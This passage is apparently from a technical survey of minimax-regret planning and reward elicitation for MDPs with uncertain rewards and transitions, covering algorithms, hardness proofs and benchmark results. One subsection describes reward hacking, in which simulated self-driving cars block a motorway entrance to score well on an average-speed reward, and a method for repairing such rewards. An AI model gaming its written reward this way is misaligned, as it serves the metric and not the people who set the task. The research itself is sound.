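Zilberstein and colleagues want to learn how people weigh six results of the US system for allocating donor hearts, which goes beyond finding a policy with low regret. The results are life-years gained per transplant, survival on the waiting list, the transplant rate, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. They assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of these results. Each question shows two hypothetical sets of results for the whole system, and the participant picks one or answers that they are too close to call.

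The weights have to remain useful when the options change. New patients, donors or medical practices change which allocation policies are possible, and a regret bound for one set of policies need not hold for another. For example, after the user has said that r₁ is at least 2, P has a max regret of zero. If a third policy then becomes available that visits the pair with reward r₃ four times, it could earn 40 while P earns 17, and the max regret of P rises to 23. The earlier questions did not cover r₃ because it was irrelevant at the time. Zilberstein and colleagues also need each person's weights to average them across the group.

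Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, it asks the user at most 30 questions, each of which divides the set of weights that remain possible through a central point. If this does not determine the weights closely enough, the second phase sorts sample outcomes by asking the user to compare them, then eliminates other outcomes that the ordering shows to be worse. The second phase gives a bound in advance on the expected number of questions, and this bound grows roughly with the square of the number of objectives.

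The 26 participants, from academic communities, answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded others who gave up, after an average of 8.3 questions. Forty comparisons may therefore be too many for an unpaid volunteer, even with only six weights to learn. Life-years gained received the largest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28.

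Each participant's learned weights were tested on ten more random questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Allowing a utility error of 0.1 raised the figure to 91.2%. Some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent answers and some from the assumption of a weighted sum. In either case, a method that treats every answer as an exact constraint would be risky with real people. For the 13 participants who explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of the 130 answers, while language models that also had the explanations predicted at most 79.2%, a difference of four answers.

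In simulations with six weights and correct answers, the new algorithm needed fewer questions than a version of minimax regret. To make the methods comparable, Zilberstein and colleagues defined regret over all possible directions of the weights, so low regret required accurate weights. This removed the main advantage of regret-based questioning, its ability to ignore rewards that don't affect the decision. The result therefore does not show that minimax regret is slower at finding a good policy.

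The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The same elicited weights define utility in this test, so the result shows that the policy serves these participants' values well, but not that patients or doctors would share them.

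### Repairing a reward function

People can often write down a reward function that is mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from such a function and uses comparisons to correct it. Reward hacking means an agent scores well on the written reward while failing at the intended task. In the paper's traffic simulation, the written reward is the average speed of the vehicles. The self-driving cars learn to block a motorway entrance, which keeps the traffic already on the motorway moving fast.

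The method trains a policy on the current reward function and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The user says which of two complete runs (trajectories) is better, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the written reward. Training discourages changes where the written reward already ranks the two runs correctly, and otherwise favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's.

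A theoretical variant is closer to the regret-based methods. It tracks the policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. If comparing the usual two policies would reveal too little, it selects the pair from this set whose expected behaviour differs most in ways that earlier comparisons have not covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that its total loss while learning grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This loss is regret in the online-learning sense, not max regret over a feasible reward set.

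The experiments always compared the current policy with the reference policy instead of using this fallback, because finding the set of possibly optimal policies is intractable for complex neural-network rewards. The experiments also simulated the user's preferences. In four simulated tasks, including insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, the method matched or outperformed every alternative within the available number of comparisons. It also remained effective with a randomly initialized reference policy.

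Like CS, the method asks mostly about behaviour that the current policy produces, where an error in the reward does the most harm. It works on problems far too large for the 2009 algorithm, such as the pandemic task, where 312 continuous numbers describe each state. But it does not compute how much the repaired policy could still lose, so the user has no figure to help decide when to stop answering.

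## Computing with policies that are optimal for some reward, 2010 to 2012

A program that questions a user has to recompute the minimax regret after every answer, and the exact method of 2009 is too slow for this unless the MDP is very small. In 2010, Regan and Boutilier proposed doing most of the computation in advance, by listing every policy that the adversary could need as an alternative to the chosen one.

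### The worst rival is always on the list

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. To maximize the regret of a policy f, the adversary picks a reward function r in R and then the best policy for r, which is nondominated by definition. The max regret of f is therefore its largest pairwise max regret against any nondominated policy.

This removes the product of two unknowns that made the 2009 subproblem hard. Once g is a particular policy from the list, its occupancy frequencies are known numbers, and a small linear program finds the reward function that most favours g over f:

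maximize r·g − r·f, subject to Cr ≤ d

The planner solves this program once for each g on the list and keeps the largest result. The rest of the 2009 procedure, which adds one constraint at a time to the master problem, stays the same.

Xu and Mannor had already put such a list into a single large linear program. When Regan and Boutilier tried this program on random MDPs with three to seven states, it took more than 100 seconds once the list had over 1,000 policies. As the number of states grew, it became slower than even the 2009 integer program, while the many small programs stayed much faster. These times exclude making the list, which is the slowest part.

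The list needs only one optimal policy for each reward function. If two policies are both optimal for a reward function, so is every mixture of them, so a list of all optimal policies could be infinite. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term "coverage set" for a set that contains at least one optimal policy for every weighting of the objectives.

### Optimal value as a function of the reward

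Let V(r) be the best return that any policy can earn under r. Each policy's return is linear in r, so V is the maximum of many linear functions. Its graph is convex and consists of flat pieces, one for each policy on the list. In the three-policy example, let w be the weight on hypothesis 1, so that R runs from w = 0 to w = 1. Then

V(w) = max{ 6 − 6w, 5, 1 + 11w }

B gives the maximum up to w = 1/6, Safe from 1/6 to 4/11, and A from 4/11 onwards, so all three are nondominated. A fourth action with a return of 4 under both hypotheses would be dominated, because V never falls below 5.

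Planning in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same structure. The agent cannot see which state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each state. The expected return of a fixed plan is linear in these probabilities, and the best achievable return is again a maximum of linear functions. In an IRMDP, the unknown rewards take the place of the probabilities. Regan and Boutilier adapted two existing algorithms for finding the useful plans in a POMDP.

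### The πWitness algorithm

The algorithm they published in 2010, πWitness, follows a POMDP algorithm called Witness. It builds the list as follows:

1. Choose any reward function in R, solve the MDP for it, and put the optimal policy on the list.
2. Take a policy f from the list, a state s and an action a. Form an adjusted policy f′ that takes action a at the first step if the process starts in s, and otherwise does the same as f.
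3. Search for a reward function under which f′ beats every policy h on the list, by solving the linear program: maximize δ, subject to r·f′ − r·h ≥ δ for every h on the list, and Cr ≤ d.
4. If δ is positive, the reward function r is a witness that the list is incomplete. Solve the MDP for r, add its optimal policy to the list, and repeat step 3 with the same f′. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with another adjustment.

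The algorithm stops when no adjustment of any listed policy produces a witness, and it cannot stop too early. Suppose the list lacks an optimal policy for some reward function r, and let f be the best listed policy under r. Since f is not optimal, some change to one action at the first step raises its return, by a standard result about MDPs, provided that the process can start in any state. The adjusted policy beats every listed policy under r, so the linear program has a solution with positive δ.

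In the three-policy example, if the algorithm starts from hypothesis 1, it first puts A on the list. One adjusted policy plays Safe once and A from then on, so its return is 0.5 + 0.9(1 + 11w) = 1.4 + 9.9w. It beats A by 0.4 − 1.1w. This margin is largest at w = 0, so the algorithm adds B, the optimal policy there. The same adjusted policy still beats both A and B at w = 5/17, but only by 0.08. Solving the MDP at that point adds Safe, which beats A and B there by 0.76. No adjusted policy can now beat all three, so the algorithm stops.

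### How long the list can be

πWitness runs in time polynomial in the number of states, actions, constraints on R and policies on the finished list. Each listed policy leads to one unsuccessful search for every state-action pair, and each successful search adds a policy. With ten states, five actions and a final list of 1,000 policies, πWitness makes 50,000 unsuccessful searches and 999 successful ones. Each search solves a linear program with 51 unknowns and a constraint for every policy listed so far.

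This does not contradict the NP-hardness of minimax regret, because the list can be exponentially long. Suppose each reward can independently take any value from 0 to 1. Then for any deterministic policy, R includes the reward function that gives 1 for that policy's actions and 0 for all others. Under this reward function, the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. Every deterministic policy is therefore nondominated, and with ten states and five actions there are nearly ten million of them.

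Rewards with more structure give shorter lists of policies. Regan and Boutilier tested rewards that are sums of terms, each depending on one yes-or-no feature of the state. With two such features, the average list grew only from 3.5 policies at 4 states to 11.3 at 64 states, and the time to find it grew from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. Adding features had a much larger effect than adding states, as these averages over 20 random MDPs with 64 states show.

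| Features in the reward | Reward dimensions | Policies on the list | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The dimensions here count two numbers for each feature, one for "yes" and one for "no". (Regan and Boutilier describe the rewards in the test with 4 to 64 states as two-dimensional, but those rewards have two features, so they match the second row.) Only the difference between a feature's two numbers can affect the choice of policy, since raising both by the same amount adds the same amount to every return. Lists also varied greatly in length between MDPs of the same size. With four features, the standard deviation was 5,514, almost as large as the average.

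### Working with part of the list

A planner can save time by using only some of the nondominated policies as rivals. Let V̂(r) be the best return that any policy on the shortened list earns under r. The value error of the list is its largest shortfall:

ε = max over r in R of [ V(r) − V̂(r) ]

Regan and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret computed from the short list is at most ε too low, and that the resulting policy has a max regret at most 2ε above the true minimum.

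The bound tightens to ε if the planner can choose any policy and only the policies it is compared against come from the short list. Under any reward r, the computed policy's regret is its loss against the best listed policy plus that listed policy's shortfall from the optimum. The loss is at most the computed minimax regret, which never exceeds the true minimum, and the shortfall is at most ε. The computed policy's maximum regret is therefore within ε of the true minimum. The larger bound of 2ε also covers planners who may only mix policies from the short list, as in Xu and Mannor's linear program.

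Suppose B is missing from the list in the three-policy example. The value error ε is 1, which occurs under hypothesis 2, where B earns 6 and Safe earns 5. The planner computes a minimax regret of 2.55 and plays A with probability 7/11 and Safe otherwise. The true max regret of this policy is 3.55, the computed value plus ε. This is 0.36 above the true minimum of 3.18.

To find the most useful policies early, Regan and Boutilier made πWitness work first on the policies that had raised V̂ the most when it added them. They tested this on 30 random MDPs with 256 states, five actions and three reward features. The first 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%, and πWitness found them in under two hours on average. Each regret computation with this list took less than 0.4 seconds. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough for the same accuracy, and each computation took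 less than 0.2 seconds.

Two hours of preparation is acceptable if the program does it once, before it asks any questions. The 2% is less reassuring, because Regan and Boutilier measured it against the exact minimax regret, which they had also computed. πWitness does not compute ε while it runs, so a planner who stops it after 500 policies has no guarantee about the policies still missing.

### Moving from one reward region to the next

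*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents a much faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of R, and together the regions cover R, so an algorithm that can move from any region to its neighbours will eventually reach them all.

A policy is optimal for r when V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state and action, where V and Q are the values of that policy. Both sides are linear in r, so the region of reward functions for which the policy is optimal is a polytope with at most one boundary for each state-action pair. To cross a boundary, Oh and Kim use a linear program to find a reward function in R that violates one of these inequalities by a small margin and satisfies the rest. They then solve the MDP for that reward function and add the optimal policy to their set if it is new.

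In the three-policy example, the region of A ends at w = 4/11. Crossing that boundary leads to Safe, whose region ends at w = 1/6, and crossing the second boundary leads to B. The new reward function should lie close to the boundary just crossed, because the algorithm could otherwise skip a narrow region.

The inequalities for one policy do not involve the other policies on the list, so the time per step does not depend on the list's length, and the total running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies. In πWitness, every new policy adds a constraint to all later searches. Geometric traversal was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness on the larger random MDPs. Making the list still took most of the total time with either algorithm.

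Oh and Kim also give an approximate version that follows random straight lines through R. It calculates where the line leaves the current policy's region, solves the MDP just beyond that point, and repeats these steps until it reaches the edge of R, where it starts a new line. This requires no linear programs. The next table compares it with πWitness, stopped early, on random MDPs with 64 states and four reward dimensions. The complete lists for these MDPs averaged about 10,700 policies.

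| Error in minimax regret | Straight lines: time | Straight lines: policies | πWitness: time | πWitness: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 19 seconds | 576 | 147 seconds | 56 |
| Below 5% | 26 seconds | 730 | 243 seconds | 72 |
| Below 1% | 33 seconds | 842 | Not within 20 minutes | – |

The four-dimensional rewards here gave about a thousand times as many policies as those of 2010. This is probably because the 2010 rewards were built from two yes-or-no features, which leave only two differences that matter, so the 2010 tests with eight dimensions are the closer comparison.

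The straight-line version is nine times faster at the 5% level, but its list is ten times longer. The planner solves one small linear program per listed policy each time it looks for a new constraint, so a longer list slows the response to each user's answer. If a system can compute the list overnight and then question many users, the shorter list from πWitness may be better.

### Changing the list as answers arrive

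In 2011, Regan and Boutilier introduced the nondominated region vertex (NRV) algorithm, which provides the error guarantee that πWitness lacks. It adapts a POMDP method from Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 doctoral thesis. Even an incomplete list of policies divides R into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, V̂ is linear, so V − V̂ is convex and has its maximum at a corner. NRV solves the MDP at every corner, adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error, and recalculates the regions. The largest error at any corner is exactly ε, so the planner knows ε at every stage.

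If the list contains A and B, their regions meet at w = 5/17. The error is 0.76 there and zero at both ends of R, so NRV adds Safe. The new regions meet at 1/6 and 4/11, where the error is zero, which proves the list is complete.

On random MDPs with 128 states, 500 policies reduced ε to well under 1% of its initial value, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly 0.1%. NRV was faster than πWitness with low-dimensional rewards, but the difference shrank as the dimension grew, probably because higher-dimensional polytopes tend to have many more corners.

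Regan and Boutilier also update the list while the user answers questions. Each answer removes reward functions from R, and some listed policies are then no longer optimal for any that remain. For example, if the user says that A's reward is at least 0.65, w must be at least ½. Only A is optimal in that range, so the program can drop Safe and B. It tests each policy with a linear program similar to the one in πWitness, but can skip the test if the reward function for which the policy was first added to the list is still feasible.

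Dropping policies makes room for NRV to add new ones for the part of R that remains, so the list becomes more accurate without getting longer. The updates can run in the background, since a list accurate to within ε stays accurate to within ε as R shrinks.

They tested this on the system that helps people with dementia wash their hands, using a list with less than 5% of the nondominated policies. The program needed almost 35 questions to reduce the upper bound on minimax regret to 20% of its initial value with a fixed list, compared with about 12 when it updated the list. The fixed list also kept the bound from reaching zero, because the bound is the computed minimax regret plus ε, and ε stays positive while the list lacks a policy that might be optimal for one of the remaining rewards.

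### Improvements since 2015

Most later progress came from multi-objective planning, in which the reward is a weighted sum of several objectives and the planner wants a good policy for every set of weights. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) build a convex coverage set, which corresponds to the list of nondominated policies. They choose which weights to try next using the same result by Cheng that NRV uses, but they learn each policy by reinforcement learning, so the method also works with neural networks, for example to control a simulated robot arm.

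In each state, Alegre and colleagues' agent takes the action with the highest value under any listed policy, given the current weights. The agent performs at least as well as the best listed policy and can do better. In a small treasure-hunting task, three policies combined this way were enough to recover the whole coverage set.

Li, Ju and Shroff's *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) is the most direct improvement on geometric traversal for MDPs with known transitions. It proves that neighbouring policies almost always differ in only one state. Li and colleagues solve one MDP at the start and then only evaluate policies that differ from a listed one by a single action, whereas Oh and Kim solve a new MDP each time they cross a boundary. With five or eight states and four objectives, the running time of Li and colleagues' method grew much more slowly than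 that of optimistic linear support, the method that Alegre and colleagues extend.

"Almost always" means that exceptions have probability zero if the transitions and rewards are drawn at random. A hand-built model with symmetries or repeated numbers could still be an exception. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a similar result in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, for problems where the objective is the average cost per step instead of a discounted sum.

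*Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016), a later study that stays closer to reward elicitation, computes an approximate list once and reuses it for many users, each of whom answers comparison questions until one policy is left. On MDPs with 128 states and three-dimensional reward vectors, simulated users answered 16 questions on average, compared with 42 for Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration, with nearly the same final error. Serving 50 users took about four hours of computing, compared with six minutes for interactive value iteration, so the method is worthwhile only if the users' time is much more valuable than the computer's.

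None of these experiments measures minimax regret or includes πWitness or geometric traversal, so it is unknown how much the newer methods would speed up solving an IRMDP. Multi-objective methods usually cover all non-negative weights, so a planner would have to restrict them to R. Like any method that produces the complete list, they also take at least as long as writing the list down.

A short list of policies can also be the end result, if the planner will learn the true rewards just before acting but can prepare only a few policies. The planner's largest possible regret is then the value error ε. In the three-policy example, the best single policy has a regret of up to 3.18, and preparing both A and B reduces this to 0.76. Engelen and colleagues study the same quantity for uncertain transitions. Lutz and colleagues found that adding a second policy consistently gave the largest reduction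 in regret on their benchmarks.

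## Uncertain transitions as well as rewards, 2013 to 2026

The methods so far assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities and is unsure only of the rewards. Often the transitions are uncertain too. Two patients in the same state may respond differently to the same drug, and a rescue team may not know which routes a flood has blocked. Each hypothesis is then a complete MDP, or model, with its own transitions and rewards. The definitions of regret and minimax regret stay the same, but minimax regret becomes much harder to compute.

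### One policy with several sets of frequencies

With known transitions, a policy has a single set of occupancy frequencies f, and a finite list of reward hypotheses leads to one linear program. With uncertain transitions, the same policy visits states at different rates under different models. It therefore has separate frequencies fₖ for each model k, and each model has its own polytope Fₖ of achievable frequencies. The planner has to pick a point in every polytope, and all the points must come from the same policy. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, this means

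fₖ(s, a) = π(a | s) × [ total frequency of state s under model k ]

for every model, state and action. The right side multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

The problem also stops being convex when transitions are uncertain. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) gives an example with two models, restated here with rewards instead of costs. An agent picks row 0 or row 1 of a table, enters one of two rooms, and picks a column there. Row 0 gives a reward of −1 in column 0 and 0 in column 1. Row 1 gives a reward of 1 in column 0 and −1 in column 1. Under the first model, row 0 leads to room 0 and row 1 to room 1. Under the second, the rooms are swapped. The agent sees which room it is in but does not remember which row it picked.

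Always picking row 1 and column 0 earns 1 under both models, so its max regret is zero. Always picking row 0 and column 1 earns 0 under both, so its max regret is 1, yet every small change to this policy makes it worse. Occasionally picking row 1 lowers the reward because the agent still picks column 1 there, and occasionally picking column 0 lowers it because the agent is still in row 0. With only one model, the agent could first change its choice in the room it never visits, without losing reward, and then switch rows. With two models, it uses both rooms, so this no longer works. Xu's descent method, which improves a policy in small steps, could get stuck at this policy.

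When transitions are uncertain, the worst case for a given policy also need not be at a corner of the feasible set, though it is when only rewards are uncertain. Engelen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of ½. The first step leads with unknown probability x to a side state, and otherwise to a goal worth 2. From the side state, one policy returns to the start to try again, while another gives up and earns nothing. Giving up loses x(1 − x)/(4 − x) compared with trying again. This loss is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1 but about 0.07 at x = 0.54, so checking only the two ends would miss it.

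Finally, memory can become useful, because transitions are evidence about which model is true. An agent that remembered picking row 0 and then found itself in room 1 would know that the second model applies. Most of the methods below are nevertheless limited to policies that depend only on the current state, or on the state and the time step.

### Sampled models and a per-step substitute

*Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) continues work begun in 2013 and replaces the full set of models with a finite sample. Each sampled model fixes every transition and reward for a run of H steps, so the sample can represent dependence among them, such as a flood that blocks several roads at once. But the sample may miss the worst model, so a policy's max regret over the sample is only a lower bound on its max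 regret over the full set.

Minimizing max regret over the sample still involves a product of two unknowns, the probability π of taking an action and the value Q of taking it. If the policy must be deterministic, π is 0 or 1, and big-M constraints like those of the 2009 algorithm can replace the product. For randomized policies, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite it as a difference of squares:

π × Q = ((Q + π)/2)² − ((Q − π)/2)²

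For example, if Q = 8 and π = ½, the product Qπ is 4.25² − 3.75² = 4. The method then approximates each square with straight segments between break points, which gives a mixed-integer program. If the break points are w apart, each segment is at most w²/4 above the true square, so each product is off by at most w²/4. Halving w cuts this bound to a quarter but doubles the number of segments, and the errors for different actions and time steps can add up.

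Because this program scales poorly, Ahmed and colleagues also minimize substitutes for regret. Cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR) compares each action only with the highest immediate reward available in the same state, r*(s):

CEMR(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r*(s) − r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) CEMR(s′) ]

CEMR is the total penalty in an ordinary MDP where the penalty for each action is its immediate shortfall. That shortfall does not depend on what happens in other states, so dynamic programming can work backwards from the last step.

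The drawback is that CEMR ignores how an action affects later rewards. Suppose someone can either work now for a reward of 1 and get nothing later, or train now for no reward and get 10 later. Without discounting, working has a CEMR of 0 but a regret of 9, while training has a CEMR of 1 but no regret.

Ahmed and colleagues bound the difference:

regret − CEMR ≤ D × (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

D is the largest difference between two states' best immediate rewards at any one time step. The bound holds because a policy's return plus its CEMR equals the sum of the best immediate rewards along its route, and the optimal policy cannot earn more than the sum of the best immediate rewards along the route it takes. If every state offers the same best immediate reward, D is zero and CEMR never understates regret. If the best immediate reward ranges from 2 to 5, with γ = 0.95 and ten steps, regret could exceed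 CEMR by as much as 24. A similar bound limits how far CEMR can exceed regret.

Their other substitute, one-step regret, is the lowest regret a planner can reach by changing the policy at no more than one time step. They minimize it with a local search that stops when no change at a single time step helps. In tests on stock control and disaster rescue, this search consistently found policies with lower maximum regret than the other methods. CEMR came second on stock control, where dynamic programming could minimize it efficiently. Overall, both substitutes did better than the program that approximates regret directly.

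### Why backward induction fails for true regret

Dynamic programming would be just as convenient for true regret. The 2009 algorithm does not use it because it would let the adversary change the rewards at every step, which makes the adversary too powerful. A two-step example without discounting shows that this can produce the wrong policy as well as an exaggerated regret.

At the start, the agent can leave for a reward of y or enter a room. In the room, it can open a box for a reward of x or take a guaranteed reward of 4. The planner knows only that x is between 0 and 10 and y is between 0 and 8.

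| Policy | Return | Worst rewards | Max regret | Regret if the adversary can switch between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | y | x = 10, y = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Enter, open the box | x | x = 0, y = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Enter, take the 4 | 4 | x = 10 | 6 | 10 |

The best deterministic policy is to enter and take the 4, because the largest reward it can miss is 10. Backward induction starts in the room, where it selects the box because opening it can lose 4 (if x = 0), while taking the 4 can lose 6 (if x = 10). At the start, entering can lose another 4 if y = 8 and x = 0, because the room is then worth only 4. The total loss is 8, compared with 10 for leaving, so backward induction recommends entering and opening the box.

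Backward induction overstates the maximum loss from taking the 4 because it adds two losses that cannot occur together. The loss of 4 at the start requires x to be at most 4, while the loss of 6 in the room requires x to be 10. The two losses add up to 10, but no pair of rewards makes this policy lose more than 6.

### The regret Bellman equation

Rigter and colleagues nevertheless found a way to apply dynamic programming to regret, as an approximation. For a single model, let gap(s, a) be the optimal value of state s minus the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Without discounting, and with rewards in place of their costs, their regret Bellman equation is

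regret(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ gap(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) regret(s′) ]

Adding up the gaps along a run cancels the optimal values of the intermediate states, which leaves the optimal return minus the policy's return. The equation has the same form as the one for CEMR, but the gap includes future rewards. In the training example, the gap for working is 9, which is its true regret.

The equation is exact for any one model. To handle several models, their algorithm lets the adversary choose a new model at every step and works backwards. The published paper claimed that this gives the exact minimax regret if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that the rewards and transitions for one state-action pair place no restriction on those for any other. Rigter withdraws this claim in his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023).

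The box example shows that independence alone does not make the method exact. The rewards x and y vary independently, but the gap at the start depends on the optimal value of the room, which depends on x. The adversary can therefore use one value of x at the start and another in the room. The method would be exact if the uncertainties were independent and each state had the same optimal value under every model, but then minimax regret would coincide with maximin. Rigter considers the error minor because independence is usually unrealistic and the paper's experiments concern dependent uncertainties.

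The result of the calculation is still a valid upper bound on the policy's max regret, since an adversary who may switch models can also choose not to. Rigter and colleagues prove that it overstates max regret by at most

(δ_C + 2δ_V + 2δ_P C H) × H

where H is the largest expected number of steps to the goal and C is the highest cost of a step. The three δ terms limit how much costs, optimal values and transition probabilities can differ between models. This limit shrinks to zero as the models become alike, but it can be too loose to use. With H = 10, C = 1, δ_C = 0.1, δ_V = 1 and δ_P = 0.05, it is 31, although no policy in such a problem can have a regret above 10.

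### Switching models only every n steps

Rigter and colleagues tighten the bound by letting the adversary switch models only every n steps. The planner commits to a plan for the next n steps, and the adversary picks one model for all of them. With n = 2, the adversary can no longer switch models in the box example, so the max regret calculated for taking the 4 is the correct value of 6, and taking the 4 is again the best deterministic choice. In general, multiplying n by a whole number never raises the lowest bound the planner can reach.

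The drawback is that each update requires solving a mixed-integer program whose size grows exponentially with n, because the agent can reach more states in n steps as n increases. The total number of states matters much less, since it only determines how many of these programs the algorithm solves.

Rigter and colleagues tested their method on three problems, one of them medical. A patient's health has 20 levels, a doctor chooses among three treatments each day for several days, and the cost depends on the patient's health on the final day. They generated 250 versions of the problem, each with 15 models of how patients respond. A method's score on each version was its max regret divided by that of the worst method. As n increased, their method's average score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 to 0.50, while its average computing time rose from 5 to 21 to 78 seconds. On 100 new models for each version,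 the scores were 0.67, 0.64 and 0.63, so part of the gain was specific to the 15 models used for planning.

CEMR scored about 0.9 on the same problem, even after Rigter and colleagues extended it to plan over n steps. It had good results on stock control, and the timing of the costs likely explains the difference. When only the final day matters, every earlier treatment has the same immediate cost, so CEMR cannot distinguish good treatments from bad ones.

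The exact mixed-integer program for deterministic policies was too slow for the medical problem, given an average time limit of ten minutes. It did well on the smaller versions of the other two problems, disaster rescue and steering an underwater glider through uncertain currents. With larger n, however, the approximate method achieved lower max regret than the exact program. It can do this because its plans can depend on the time step within each block of n steps, whereas the program's policies depend only on the state.

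### Hardness for a list of models

If the planner may randomize, minimizing maximum regret over a finite list of possible models is easy when only the rewards are uncertain. Lutz and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-hard when the models differ in their transitions. Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three conditions such as "a is true" or "b is false".

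The reduction creates one MDP for each clause. Each MDP has one state per variable, and the agent visits these in order, choosing true or false in each. If the choice satisfies the clause, the agent moves to a "satisfied" state and earns 1. Otherwise it moves on to the next variable, and it earns 0 if it passes the last one without satisfying the clause. The MDPs have the same reward function and differ only in their transitions.

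Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best return in each MDP is 1. A policy therefore has a max regret of zero exactly when its choices satisfy every clause. For example, if the clauses are "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or d", setting a to true and b to false satisfies both. Setting a and b to true and d to false fails the second clause, which gives a regret of 1.

Lutz and colleagues state the theorem for deterministic policies, but randomizing does not avoid the difficulty, because a randomized policy has zero regret only if every assignment it can produce satisfies every clause. Their proof also ignores discounting, which would reduce the value of satisfying a clause late. Raising the rewards for later variables to cancel the discount would fix the proof.

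This construction needs as many models as there are clauses. Li shows that two models are enough if the policy must be deterministic. The proof uses the partition problem, as does the proof for two reward hypotheses, but here the transitions determine which of the two actions in each state avoids a cost. Li's theorem is about worst-case cost, but it also applies to regret because the lowest achievable cost is zero under both models.

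Engelen and colleagues prove that minimizing max regret is NP-hard for randomized policies, even if the uncertain transitions are independent and each has only two possible next states. Maximin, by contrast, can be computed efficiently when transitions are independent. Because of the hardness result, probably no efficient algorithm can achieve what Rigter and colleagues originally claimed.

### KAPS and the value of a second policy

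KAPS is the group-by-group policy search of Lutz and colleagues mentioned earlier. To get a lower bound on the max regret of every policy in a group, it solves each MDP separately using only the actions that the group allows, and takes the largest loss relative to the unrestricted optimum. In the three-policy example, the loss from forbidding A is 7 under hypothesis 1. Since A has a max regret of 5, the search can discard every deterministic policy without A. To find good policies early, KAPS also solves the average of the MDPs and tries the resulting policy on all of them.

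Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with earlier methods on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. KAPS found the lowest max regret on 11 and came within 0.01 of it on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues. On the smaller disaster-rescue problem, KAPS took about a second to find a solution with a max regret of 0.34 and prove it optimal. The mixed-integer program had reached 0.56 after five minutes, and a three-step version of the method of Rigter and colleagues reached 0.57.

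A much simpler method solves each MDP separately and keeps whichever resulting policy has the lowest max regret over the whole list. On five of the 13 problems, it matched KAPS within about a second. But it gives no lower bound, so a planner who used it alone would not know how much better another policy could be.

KAPS can also compute several policies for a planner who will learn the true MDP just before acting. An outer search divides the MDPs into k groups, and the search described above finds one policy for each group. The second policy brought the largest drop in regret on every benchmark and eliminated regret on a power-management problem with six MDPs and a navigation problem with seven. With so few MDPs, though, two policies already cover a large share of the possibilities.

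Engelen and colleagues found the same pattern when two parameters could vary continuously. In a data-centre cooling problem, the estimated maximum regret was 14.3 with one policy, 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. In their largest drone problem, adding a second policy reduced it from 0.126 to 0.017. These estimates come from 1,000 random parameter settings, so the true maximum could be higher.

They also dropped the assumption that the planner learns the true model in advance. Instead, an algorithm tried out the prepared policies and recommended the one that seemed best. With ten policies for the data centre, it recommended the best one in only about half of the tests after 10,000 trial runs, although by then its recommendations lost very little compared with the best policy. With fewer policies, it identified the best one sooner.

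## Rewards inferred from designers and demonstrators, 2007 to 2026

An agent can also learn what people want without asking them questions. By performing the task, demonstrators show which outcomes they prefer. Designers who write a reward function for a few test situations give some evidence of what they want in others. Neither source determines the rewards completely, so both leave a set of reward hypotheses, often with a probability for each. The main methods based on these sources guard against bad cases, but they usually evaluate the policy's return or compare it with the demonstrator's instead of using minimax regret.

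### Doing at least as well as a demonstrator

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, considered an agent that watches an expert but does not know the reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, with unknown non-negative weights that add up to 1. If e stands for the expert's occupancy frequencies, the agent chooses the policy f that maximizes its worst-case advantage over the expert:

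min over r in R of [ r·f − r·e ]

An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's average feature values, so its agent gets roughly the expert's return and cannot do much better. Syed and Schapire's agent can outperform an expert who performs badly, because it is given information about which features are good.

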